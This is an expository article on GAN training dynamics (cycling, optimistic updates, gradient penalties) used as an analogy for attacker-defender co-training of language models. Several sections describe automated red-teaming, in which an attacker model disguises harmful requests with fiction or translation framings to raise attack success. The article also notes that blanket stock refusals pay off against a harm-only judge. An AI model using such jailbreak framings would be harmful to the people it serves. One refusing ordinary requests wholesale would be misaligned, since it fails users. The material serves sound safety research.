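# GAN training dynamics as an analogy for attacker-defender training of language models

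## What a GAN is, what attacker-defender training is, and how the two are matched

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator estimates whether a sample came from real data or from the generator. As the discriminator gets better at telling real from generated samples, the generator has to produce more convincing ones.

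Since 2022, researchers have made language models safer with a training loop that resembles GAN training. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make a second model, the defender, produce something harmful. The defender learns to respond well to those prompts, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the result. GAN training has long had problems. The two networks can cycle without converging, learning can stall, and the generator can lose most of its variety. If the two loops are alike in the ways that cause these problems, a decade of work on them applies directly to language-model safety. Otherwise, that work could lead engineers to the wrong fixes.

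### The two networks and their value function

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$; fresh noise gives fresh samples, and together these form a distribution, $p_g$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. One formula, the value function, scores both networks:

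$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples numbers near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples numbers near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and $G$ to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, because real data never pass through the generator. The 2014 algorithm alternates between $k$ discriminator steps and one generator step, and the paper used $k = 1$.

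Suppose the generator stands still for a moment. Each possible sample $x$ then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the value, and a little calculus puts the maximum at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

The best discriminator scores a sample by dividing its frequency in the real data by the sum of its frequencies in the real and generated data. Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator produces 90% cats and 10% dogs. The best discriminator gives cats 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), about 0.36, and dogs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 0.83. Because dogs score higher, training pushes the generator to produce more of them.

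Substituting $D^*$ into the value function gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, which means it reproduces the variety in the data too. At this solution of the game, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and the value is $-\log 4$, about −1.39, compared with about −1.18 with 90% cats.

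Training is not guaranteed to get there. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that each update changes the distribution $p_g$ directly, as if one could adjust the probability of each possible picture separately. Under these assumptions the generator's problem is convex, so small downhill steps reach the lowest point. Real training changes network weights, each of which affects the probability of many pictures at once, and the problem is no longer convex. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their networks lack theoretical guarantees and justify using them by how well such networks perform in practice. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) says more directly that the convergence results do not apply to real training because they depend on convexity.

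### Best responses and equilibrium

A GAN is a game in the technical sense, because each network's score depends on weights that only the other network's training controls. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as with a single value function that one side raises and the other lowers. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed opponent; $D^*$ is the discriminator's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. For a payoff $f(x,y)$ that the first player maximises and the second minimises, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, write the condition as

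$$f(x, y^*) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x^*, y) \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

In the idealised GAN, the equilibrium is the matching generator together with the discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator can be very different from its equilibrium strategy. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved that against a fixed, continuous discriminator, an optimal generator can map every noise input to whichever sample the discriminator rates most likely to be real. In the cat-and-dog example, if the discriminator is frozen at 0.36 for cats and 0.83 for dogs, the best generator produces only dogs. If the discriminator is then retrained on that output, its ratings become 1 for cats and about 0.33 for dogs, so the best generator produces only cats. At equilibrium, the discriminator rates everything ½,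 so if it were frozen there, every generator would do equally well against it. The generator keeps matching the full data distribution because the discriminator's ratings would change if the generator's output shifted.

Practitioners also depart from the zero-sum form. When the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence, the term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes flat and the generator's gradient vanishes. Practitioners usually train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a strong gradient in that case. Goodfellow points out that no single value function describes the game after this change.

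### One round of attacker-defender training

In the language-model loop, a round starts from a seed request, typically a harmful one from a public benchmark. The attacker rewrites the seed into an attack prompt that keeps the intent but disguises it. The defender answers the attack prompt, and the judge scores the answer. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce high-scoring attacks and the defender more likely to give good answers. When both updates happen in the same run, so that each model faces a changing opponent, the procedure is called co-training.

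Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a plain version of this. In each pass an attacker with 14 billion parameters wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, a smaller defender answered, and a fixed classifier gave an attack 1 if it had succeeded and 0 if not. In an image GAN the generator's gradient flows back through the discriminator. Here no derivative runs from the verdict through the text, so the attacker trains by policy gradient, a method that needs only the reward and makes well-rewarded samples more likely. Each attack's reward counts relative to the other attacks on the same behaviour:

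$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward signal. The loss also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the attacker's output distribution away from that of the original model. After every two attacker updates the defender trained on pairs that preferred a short refusal to the harmful answer.

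A defender could pass such a test by refusing every request, but it would be useless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes harmless seeds, which the attacker makes look suspicious, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. The attacker's reward for the outcome is the negative of the defender's, so the core of the game is zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that reversing the sign makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker is also rewarded for making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. That paper instead gives the two models objectives that conflict without being exact opposites.

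The usual measure in attacker-defender training is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as having caused a failure. An ASR means little unless the number of attempts and the judge are also reported, and papers count attempts differently. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides successful samples by all samples. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. At the end of one of Tava's runs, the first attack succeeded on 58% of behaviours, and at least one of eight attacks succeeded on 100%.

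### Two ways to match the parts

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the Microsoft paper that introduced the co-training method AdvGRPO, compares its training setup to a GAN. On harmful requests, the attacker receives a judge's score $\mathcal{A}$ as its reward and the defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$, a coupling the paper calls "analogous to the generator-discriminator dynamic in GANs". In this analogy, the attacker is the generator because it produces the samples, and the defender is the discriminator because it must respond correctly to them.

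The GAN analogy fits best when the defender is a classifier. Deng and colleagues train a generator to rewrite labelled texts so that a small safety filter mislabels them, then train the filter on its mistakes. They prove that the two converge to a Nash equilibrium, but like the 2014 GAN proof, theirs applies to updates made directly to probability distributions rather than to weights.

The other mapping puts the judge in the discriminator's place. A GAN discriminator scores samples, and the generator trains on those scores. In the language-model loop, the judge provides the scores. The defender and attacker are then both on the generating side, and together they produce the exchange that the judge scores. The match is imperfect because the judge usually stays fixed. A GAN discriminator keeps training on the generator's recent output, so a mistake in its ratings can be short-lived, whereas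 a fixed judge repeats the same mistake throughout the run. For example, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that a hate-speech classifier gave high rewards to prompts that did not draw toxic answers from the target model.

Some loops do train the scorer. Tan and colleagues update the attacker, defender and judge in turn, arguing that fixed evaluators struggle to stay reliable over time. However, training the scorer makes the problems seen in GANs more likely. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a language model partly on a learned discriminator's scores, describes mode cycling and discriminator forgetting as common failures of adversarial training.

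The choice of mapping changes what one should predict. For example, an attacker might have only two options, wrapping a harmful request in fiction or asking for the same content as a translation. At the start, fiction succeeds 60% of the time and translation 50%. If a share $q$ of the attacks uses fiction, the expected success rate is $0.6q + 0.5(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Both mappings therefore predict that the attacker will first drift toward fiction and abandon translation, even though translation works half the time.

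Suppose the defender now takes the discriminator's role and trains on a stream of fiction attacks until their success rate falls to 20%. Translation attacks now work better, so the attacker switches to them. If learning to resist translation erodes the defender's resistance to fiction, the attacker switches back and the two models cycle. If that resistance lasts, both styles stop working and the attacker needs a third. In either case, the attacker does not stay with one style, and ASR drops each time the defender catches up. Suitable remedies are those that stabilize a two-player game, such as smaller update steps or training against earlier versions of the opponent.

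If the judge plays the discriminator's role, it is fixed, whereas a GAN's discriminator would learn to counter repeated outputs. The judge rewards the thousandth attack framed as fiction as much as the first. Unless the defender quickly learns to resist these attacks, the attacker keeps using them while its attack success rate (ASR) climbs, and stabilizing the training doesn't prevent this. The remedy has to change the reward, for instance by giving less for attacks that resemble earlier ones. The defender also has an incentive to repeat itself, because giving every request the same stock refusal is a best response to a fixed judge that scores only harm.

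Tava's runs look more like the second prediction. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the average distance between the text embeddings of attacks on a given behaviour had fallen by 37% to 39%. The median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to about 40% at the end. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks to 63%. But the defender trained half as often as the attacker and at a tenth of its learning rate, so it may have been too slow to act as a discriminator. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations without a comparison run against a frozen defender.

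Real systems differ in how fast the defender learns, whether the judge learns at all, and whether the reward encourages variety. Given these differences, which failures and remedies from GAN training should we expect in the language-model loop?

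## The game xy: gradient steps that circle, and optimistic updates that settle

Cycling can occur even in a game where each player controls a single number, with no neural networks, noisy data or judge. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ as small as possible, and the other chooses $y$ to make it as large as possible. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. There, the product stays zero if only one player moves, so neither gains by moving alone. At any other point, at least one player can do better by changing their number.

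This game is also a very small GAN. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) studied a generator that only adds a number $\theta$ to mean-zero noise, and a discriminator that only multiplies its input by a number $w$. The real data have mean $v$. In a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator gives an unrestricted score instead of a probability, the value is the average score of real data minus the average score of generated data, which here is $w(v-\theta)$. Writing $x$ for the generator's error $v-\theta$ and $y$ for $w$ gives $xy$.

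### Circles, spirals and closed loops

The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. With infinitely small steps the players therefore move according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2x(-y) + 2y(x) = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium at constant distance. Suppose the generator's mean in the small GAN is too low. The discriminator raises $w$, which gives larger values higher scores, so the generator raises its mean. When the mean reaches the correct value, $w$ is at its peak, so the mean keeps rising. The discriminator then lowers $w$ until it is negative, and the mean falls back past the correct value.

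A computer has to take steps of some finite size $h$. Suppose both players update at once from the same point:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_t$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

Every step takes the players further from the origin. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that this happens because each step follows the tangent to the circle, which leads off the circle. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. With step size $h$, one lap takes about $2\pi/h$ steps and multiplies the distance from the origin by about $e^{\pi h}$, so the distance grows by 37% per lap at $h = 0.1$ and 3% at $h = 0.01$.

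If the players take turns, $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, so $y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_{t+1}$. This stops the spiral. Bailey and colleagues proved that alternating steps conserve the squared distance plus a cross term, which in this game is $x^2 + y^2 - hxy$. For any $h$ below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the players stay close to the original circle and never approach its centre.

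The table follows both rules from $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, where a lap takes about 63 steps.

| Steps | Simultaneous $(x, y)$ | Distance | Alternating $(x, y)$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.10) | 1.005 | (1.00, 0.10) | 1.005 |
| 10 | (0.57, 0.88) | 1.051 | (0.58, 0.84) | 1.024 |
| 63 | (1.37, −0.01) | 1.368 | (1.00, 0.02) | 1.001 |
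| 100 | (−1.41, −0.85) | 1.645 | (−0.86, −0.55) | 1.023 |
| 500 | (10.93, −5.03) | 12.032 | (0.96, −0.24) | 0.988 |

If the players learn at different speeds, with step sizes $h_x$ and $h_y$, a lap takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{h_x h_y}$ steps. Tava's settings slowed the defender by a factor of 20. Slowing $y$ by the same factor would stretch the 63-step lap to about 280 steps, and one player would seem to be winning steadily for the first part of it. A language model's learning rate doesn't translate directly into $h$, but a run as short as Tava's could easily end before a cycle became visible.

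### Eigenvalues: shrinking and turning

The same analysis works near an equilibrium of any smooth game $f(x,y)$. Each player's gradient gives the direction in which it moves, and together these directions form the joint gradient field $(-\partial f/\partial x,\ \partial f/\partial y)$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of this field's derivatives. For two numbers it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -f_{xx} & -f_{xy} \\ f_{yx} & f_{yy} \end{pmatrix}$$

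The diagonal entries of $J$ show how a player's gradient changes when that player moves, and the off-diagonal entries show how it changes when the opponent moves. Near the equilibrium, a simultaneous step multiplies the players' displacement from it by $I + hJ$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

An eigenvalue $a + bi$ of $J$ describes one component of that motion. The real part $a$ makes the component shrink if it is negative and grow if it is positive. The imaginary part $b$ makes it turn. Each step multiplies the component's squared size by

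$$|1 + h(a+bi)|^2 = 1 + 2ha + h^2(a^2+b^2)$$

This is below 1 only if $a$ is negative and $h$ is smaller than $2|a|/(a^2+b^2)$. So even in a game that converges, fast turning (a large $b$) forces the players to take small steps, which slows them down. With $b = 1$ and $a = -0.01$, steps of 0.02 or more don't converge. Liang and Stokes (2019), in *Interaction Matters*, proved a general version of this slowdown and attributed it to the interaction term, the off-diagonal part of the Jacobian.

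When a single network minimises a loss, the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the updates don't circle. In a two-player game, the interaction terms enter the matrix with opposite signs for the two players, which can give the eigenvalues imaginary parts. In $xy$, these terms are the only nonzero entries, so the eigenvalues are $\pm i$ and simultaneous updates don't converge at any step size.

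Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$ for the first player and $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ for the second changes the eigenvalues to $-c \pm i$, so small enough steps now spiral inward. Gradient penalties in GANs and KL penalties in language-model training can provide this damping. A penalty can also move the equilibrium, but it doesn't in this example because it pulls both players toward zero, where the equilibrium already is.

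### Averaging the path

Alternating players never settle, but the average of their positions does. Each step changes $y$ by $h$ times the current $x$, so all the $x$ values add up to the total change in $y$ divided by $h$. After $t$ steps,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{y_t - y_0}{ht}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{x_0 - x_t}{ht}$$

The players stay on a closed loop, so the numerators stay bounded while the denominators grow. At step 100 of the run in the table, the players are 1.02 from the equilibrium, and their average position is 0.19 from it. By step 500, the average is at most about 0.04 away.

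Simultaneous updates obey the same formula, but with numerators that grow exponentially. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the average of the iterates diverges too. With $h = 0.1$, this average is about 1.4 from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps, farther than the starting point.

A guarantee about the average therefore does not extend to the last iterate, the players' final position. The two can still behave differently when the players' choices are constrained. In a finite matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses the probabilities of its available actions. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, proved that with small enough alternating steps the average approaches equilibrium in every such game, with an error at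 most proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also constructed a game with two actions per player in which the last iterate fails to converge at any step size.

In a matrix game, a player can use the average of its strategies, because an average of probabilities is itself a strategy. But averaging the weights of a generator that draws cats with those of one that draws dogs doesn't necessarily give a generator that draws each half the time. A closer equivalent would be to keep both generators and pick one at random for each sample.

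GAN engineers nevertheless average weights, usually with an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t)} = \beta\,\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

In the EMA, $\beta$ sets how quickly old weights fade. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* that on $xy$ the EMA still circles the equilibrium, but at a smaller distance. The reduction depends on how long the EMA's memory is compared with a lap. On the 63-step lap above, the EMA's distance from the equilibrium is about 73% of the original with $\beta = 0.9$, 10% with $\beta = 0.99$ and 1% with $\beta = 0.999$.

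Averaging over a long stretch of training works less well in a real GAN, because the weights drift and old ones go out of date. Yazıcı and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). In their main set-up, the distance was 16.8 without averaging, 12.6 with EMA and 16.6 with an equal average over a long stretch of training. The EMA is computed outside the training loop, so it gives a better generator to keep but does not stop the two networks from cycling.

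### Steps that aim inside the circle

Changing the updates themselves can make the last iterate converge. Suppose each player could respond to the position its opponent is about to take:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_{t+1}$$

This is the simultaneous rule run backwards in time, so each step divides the squared distance by $1+h^2$ instead of multiplying it. Numerical analysts call it an implicit step. It is rarely practical in a large network, because each step requires solving a system of equations to find the next position. Two other methods need less computation because they only estimate the next position.

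The extragradient method takes a trial step first. From $(x, y)$ the players work out where an ordinary simultaneous step would put them, which is $(x - hy,\ y + hx)$. They then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradients from the trial point:

$$x' = x - h(y + hx) = x - hy - h^2x, \qquad y' = y + h(x - hy) = y + hx - h^2y$$

Compared with the simultaneous rule, each player's update has an extra term, $-h^2x$ or $-h^2y$, that pulls it straight toward zero. The sideways motion adds a fraction $h^2$ to the squared distance, and the pull removes about $2h^2$. Gidel and colleagues derived the exact factor by which each step multiplies the squared distance, $1 - h^2 + h^4$, which is below 1 for every $h$ below 1. In this game the extra terms match the damping from the quadratic costs above with $c = h$. But the extragradient pull comes from the opponent's response, so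 it points to the equilibrium even when the equilibrium is not at zero.

The trial step doubles the number of gradient computations. Optimistic updates avoid this by reusing the previous gradient. For the first player the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2h\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t) + h\,\nabla_x f(x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

and the second player does the same with the signs reversed. On $xy$ this becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,[\,y_t + (y_t - y_{t-1})\,]$$

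The bracketed term estimates the opponent's next position by assuming that $y$ will move as far as it did last time. Since $y$ last moved by about $hx$, this estimate contributes roughly the same $-h^2x$ as the extragradient method. Bailey and colleagues compare the result to a chord, which passes through the inside of the circle, whereas a tangent leaves it.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, derived the eigenvalues of the optimistic rule on $xy$. For $h$ below ½, these eigenvalues imply that the squared distance eventually shrinks by a factor of $(1+\sqrt{1-4h^2})/2$ per step. At $h = 0.1$ the factor is 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient. From the starting point in the table, both methods reduce the distance to 0.61 after 100 steps and to about 0.08 after 500.

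For payoffs of the form $x^\top A y$, where each player controls a list of numbers, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2017 that the last optimistic iterate gets within a distance of the equilibria that depends on the step size. Liang and Stokes improved this to exponential convergence at a fixed step size when $A$ is square and invertible. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends rates of this kind to harmonic games, a class of games with conflicting interests that includes rock-paper-scissors. A related fix changes momentum, which usually adds part of the previous step to the current one. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) showed that alternating updates converge on bilinear games when they subtract that part instead.

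Results on actual GANs are more mixed. Daskalakis and colleagues built an optimistic version of Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. It produced better CIFAR-10 images than ordinary Adam. When they trained GANs to generate short DNA sequences, optimistic updates worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. This fits the forecasting idea, since an opponent that takes five steps between updates is harder to predict.

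Gidel and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and measured the inception score (higher is better). On a small Wasserstein GAN, ordinary simultaneous Adam scored 6.05, Optimistic Adam 5.74 and the extragradient version 6.38. On a larger network trained with a gradient penalty, Optimistic Adam scored 7.98 and the extragradient version 7.90, both above ordinary Adam's 7.51. In a test by Yazıcı and colleagues on artificial data with 16 clusters, Optimistic Adam did no better than the baseline, but adding an EMA improved it, which they took as a sign that optimistic updates can still cycle in a real GAN. Extragradient and averaging helped more consistently in these experiments, although optimism is nearly as fast as extragradient on $xy$ with half the computation.

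### Games with curved payoffs

When the players are networks, each player's payoff curves with its own weights, and both gradients may vanish at many points. Theorists then usually look for a local min-max point, where neither player can gain by a small change to its own weights. Daskalakis and Panageas showed that, with small enough steps, every local min-max point is stable under simultaneous updates, except in borderline cases like $xy$, where an eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero. Every point that is stable under simultaneous updates is also stable under optimistic ones. Neither converse holds, so both rules can also settle at points that are not local min-max points.

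One of their examples is $f = -\tfrac18x^2 - \tfrac12y^2 + \tfrac{6}{10}xy$ at the origin. With $y$ held at 0, the first player could lower $f$ by moving in either direction, so the origin is not a local min-max point. But both eigenvalues of $J$ there are negative (−0.2 and −0.55), so the players still converge to the origin. When $x$ moves away, $y$ responds strongly enough to push $x$ back.

In another example, both rules started from 10,000 random points on a function with a single local min-max point. Simultaneous updates reached it from 78% of the starts and settled at a different stable point from 19%. Optimistic updates reached it from only 35%, settled elsewhere from 55%, and failed to converge from about 10%. On a ten-dimensional function, optimistic updates did better, reaching the intended point from 87% of starts, compared with 79% for simultaneous updates. An attacker and defender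 whose scores have stopped moving may therefore have settled at a point where either could still improve.

No known update rule is guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently in every smooth game. For a single network, gradient descent finds a point where the loss is flat to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the loss falls at every step and cannot fall forever. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that two-player games have no such steadily falling quantity in general, and connects this to the cycling seen in practice. It proves that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Earlier hardness proofs required one player's choice to limit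 the other's, but this proof covers players who choose independently, as two networks do.

Three months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for unproved assumptions about complexity. It showed that any method that learns about a game by evaluating its payoff and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between evaluations.

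Even games with simple payoffs can be hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved hardness for payoffs that are sums of terms with at most two variables multiplied together. Unlike the easy game $x^\top A y$, these payoffs include terms that multiply two variables belonging to the same player. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) gives a hardness result for games in two dimensions. A grid search is enough for a rough answer in two dimensions, so the hardness can only apply to very fine tolerances.

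These are all worst-case results about games constructed to be difficult, so a particular GAN or pair of language models may be much easier. For example, efficient methods exist when one player's payoff is concave in its own choices, even if the other player's problem is not convex. But when the players' choices are network weights, generally neither player's payoff is concave in this way.

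## The one-parameter GAN: oscillation near equilibrium and gradient penalties

The game $xy$ leaves out the logarithms of the original GAN loss. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) restores them and keeps everything else as simple as possible. The paper uses the resulting game to test the remedies that GAN engineers were then proposing. It calls the game the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which places all its probability on one point.

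### One data point and a sloping line

All the real data sit at 0. The generator has a single parameter $\theta$ and always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator gives a sample $x$ the score $\psi x$, so it is a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. A positive score means "probably generated", and $1/(1+e^{\psi x})$ is the matching probability that $x$ is real. With $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$, the 2014 value function becomes

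$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$$

With very small steps the two players move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

These are the equations of $xy$ multiplied by a shared positive factor, which changes the players' speed but not their direction. The distance from equilibrium therefore stays constant, and the players circle at any distance. At $\theta=\psi=0$ the factor is $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, so the Jacobian and its eigenvalues are

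$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^2 + \tfrac14 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \pm\tfrac{i}{2}$$

The eigenvalues have zero real part, so the oscillations don't decay. As in the $xy$ game, simultaneous steps spiral outward and small alternating steps stay on a closed loop. Taking more discriminator steps per generator step shortens the period of the oscillation but doesn't damp it.

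As in the small GAN behind $xy$, the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The loss does not flatten the slope at that moment. When $\theta=0$, real and generated samples are the same point, and every line through the origin scores both as 0, so $L$ no longer depends on $\psi$. Any nonzero slope pushes even a generator that starts exactly on the data away from it.

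Larger GANs can have the same gap. Photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values, since almost any random change to the pixels gives something that isn't a photograph. Once the generator matches the data, all the samples lie on this surface, so they don't constrain the discriminator's slope in directions that leave it. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that plain GAN training converges near equilibrium if, among other conditions, the data spread through the whole space. The Dirac-GAN shows that this result doesn't extend to data that fill only a thin part of the space.

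A straight line is a very limited discriminator, though. Mescheder and colleagues show that with the curve $\psi_1x^2+\psi_2x$, the same game can converge without any remedy. If $\psi_1$ is positive and the steps are small enough, the curve forms a bowl with its lowest point at the data, and the generator moves to that point. A real network therefore need not cycle, but the loss does not guarantee that the discriminator will learn such a curve.

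### What a gradient penalty changes

The R1 penalty charges the discriminator for its slope at real samples:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

R2 is the same penalty at generated samples. A line has the same slope everywhere, so in the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. The discriminator's equation gains a term $-\gamma\psi$, and the Jacobian at equilibrium becomes

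$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + \tfrac14 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\gamma \pm \sqrt{\gamma^2-1}}{2}$$

For any positive $\gamma$, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so training converges if the steps are small enough. Below $\gamma=1$, the square root is imaginary and the parameters spiral into the equilibrium. The spiraling stops at $\gamma=1$. Above that value, one eigenvalue moves back toward zero, roughly as $-1/(4\gamma)$, so convergence slows again.

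The table applies simultaneous steps of $h=0.1$ to this linear approximation, starting from a generator that is off target and a flat discriminator.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Motion | Share of starting distance left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.50i$ | spirals out | 113% |
| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.50i$ | spirals in slowly | 67% |
| 0.2 | $-0.10\pm0.49i$ | spirals in | 41% |
| 1 | $-0.50$ (twice) | no turning | 5% |
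| 10 | $-0.03$ and $-9.97$ | creeps in | 78% |

A strong penalty slows training because it keeps the line almost flat. With a large $\gamma$, the slope settles near $\theta/(2\gamma)$, so the generator gets very little gradient. When $\gamma$ is below $h/4$, the penalty is too weak to overcome the outward drift caused by finite simultaneous steps.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that general GANs converge with R1 or R2 alone, using simultaneous or alternating steps, if the learning rate is small and training starts close enough to equilibrium. The proof also assumes that some generator matches the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that generator.

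### A discriminator that is too good

Cycling is a problem near the target. Far from it, the generator can stop learning because the discriminator separates real from generated samples too well. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced this to thin surfaces as well. Two such surfaces in a space of many dimensions barely intersect, so a discriminator can tell real from generated samples perfectly while staying flat around nearly all of them. If the discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of a perfect one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

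$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. A better discriminator therefore leaves the generator with less to learn from.

To test this, they trained an early convolutional image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in the best case.

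The non-saturating loss, which has the generator maximise $\log D$, removes part of this problem. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated sample a 0.1% chance of being real. The original loss multiplies the generator's gradient by 0.001, and the non-saturating loss multiplies it by 0.999. On that sample the discriminator's payoff is $\log 0.999$, about −0.001, and the generator's is $\log 0.001$, about −6.9, so the two no longer sum to zero.

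When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with the new loss, the gradients grew instead of vanishing. They also became noisier, and following them made the images worse. The paper proves that the updates can have infinite variance, but the proof treats the discriminator's errors as pure random noise, an assumption the paper calls too strong. It also shows that, against an optimal discriminator, the new loss's gradient penalises unrealistic samples heavily and missing kinds of data only lightly, which is relevant to mode collapse.

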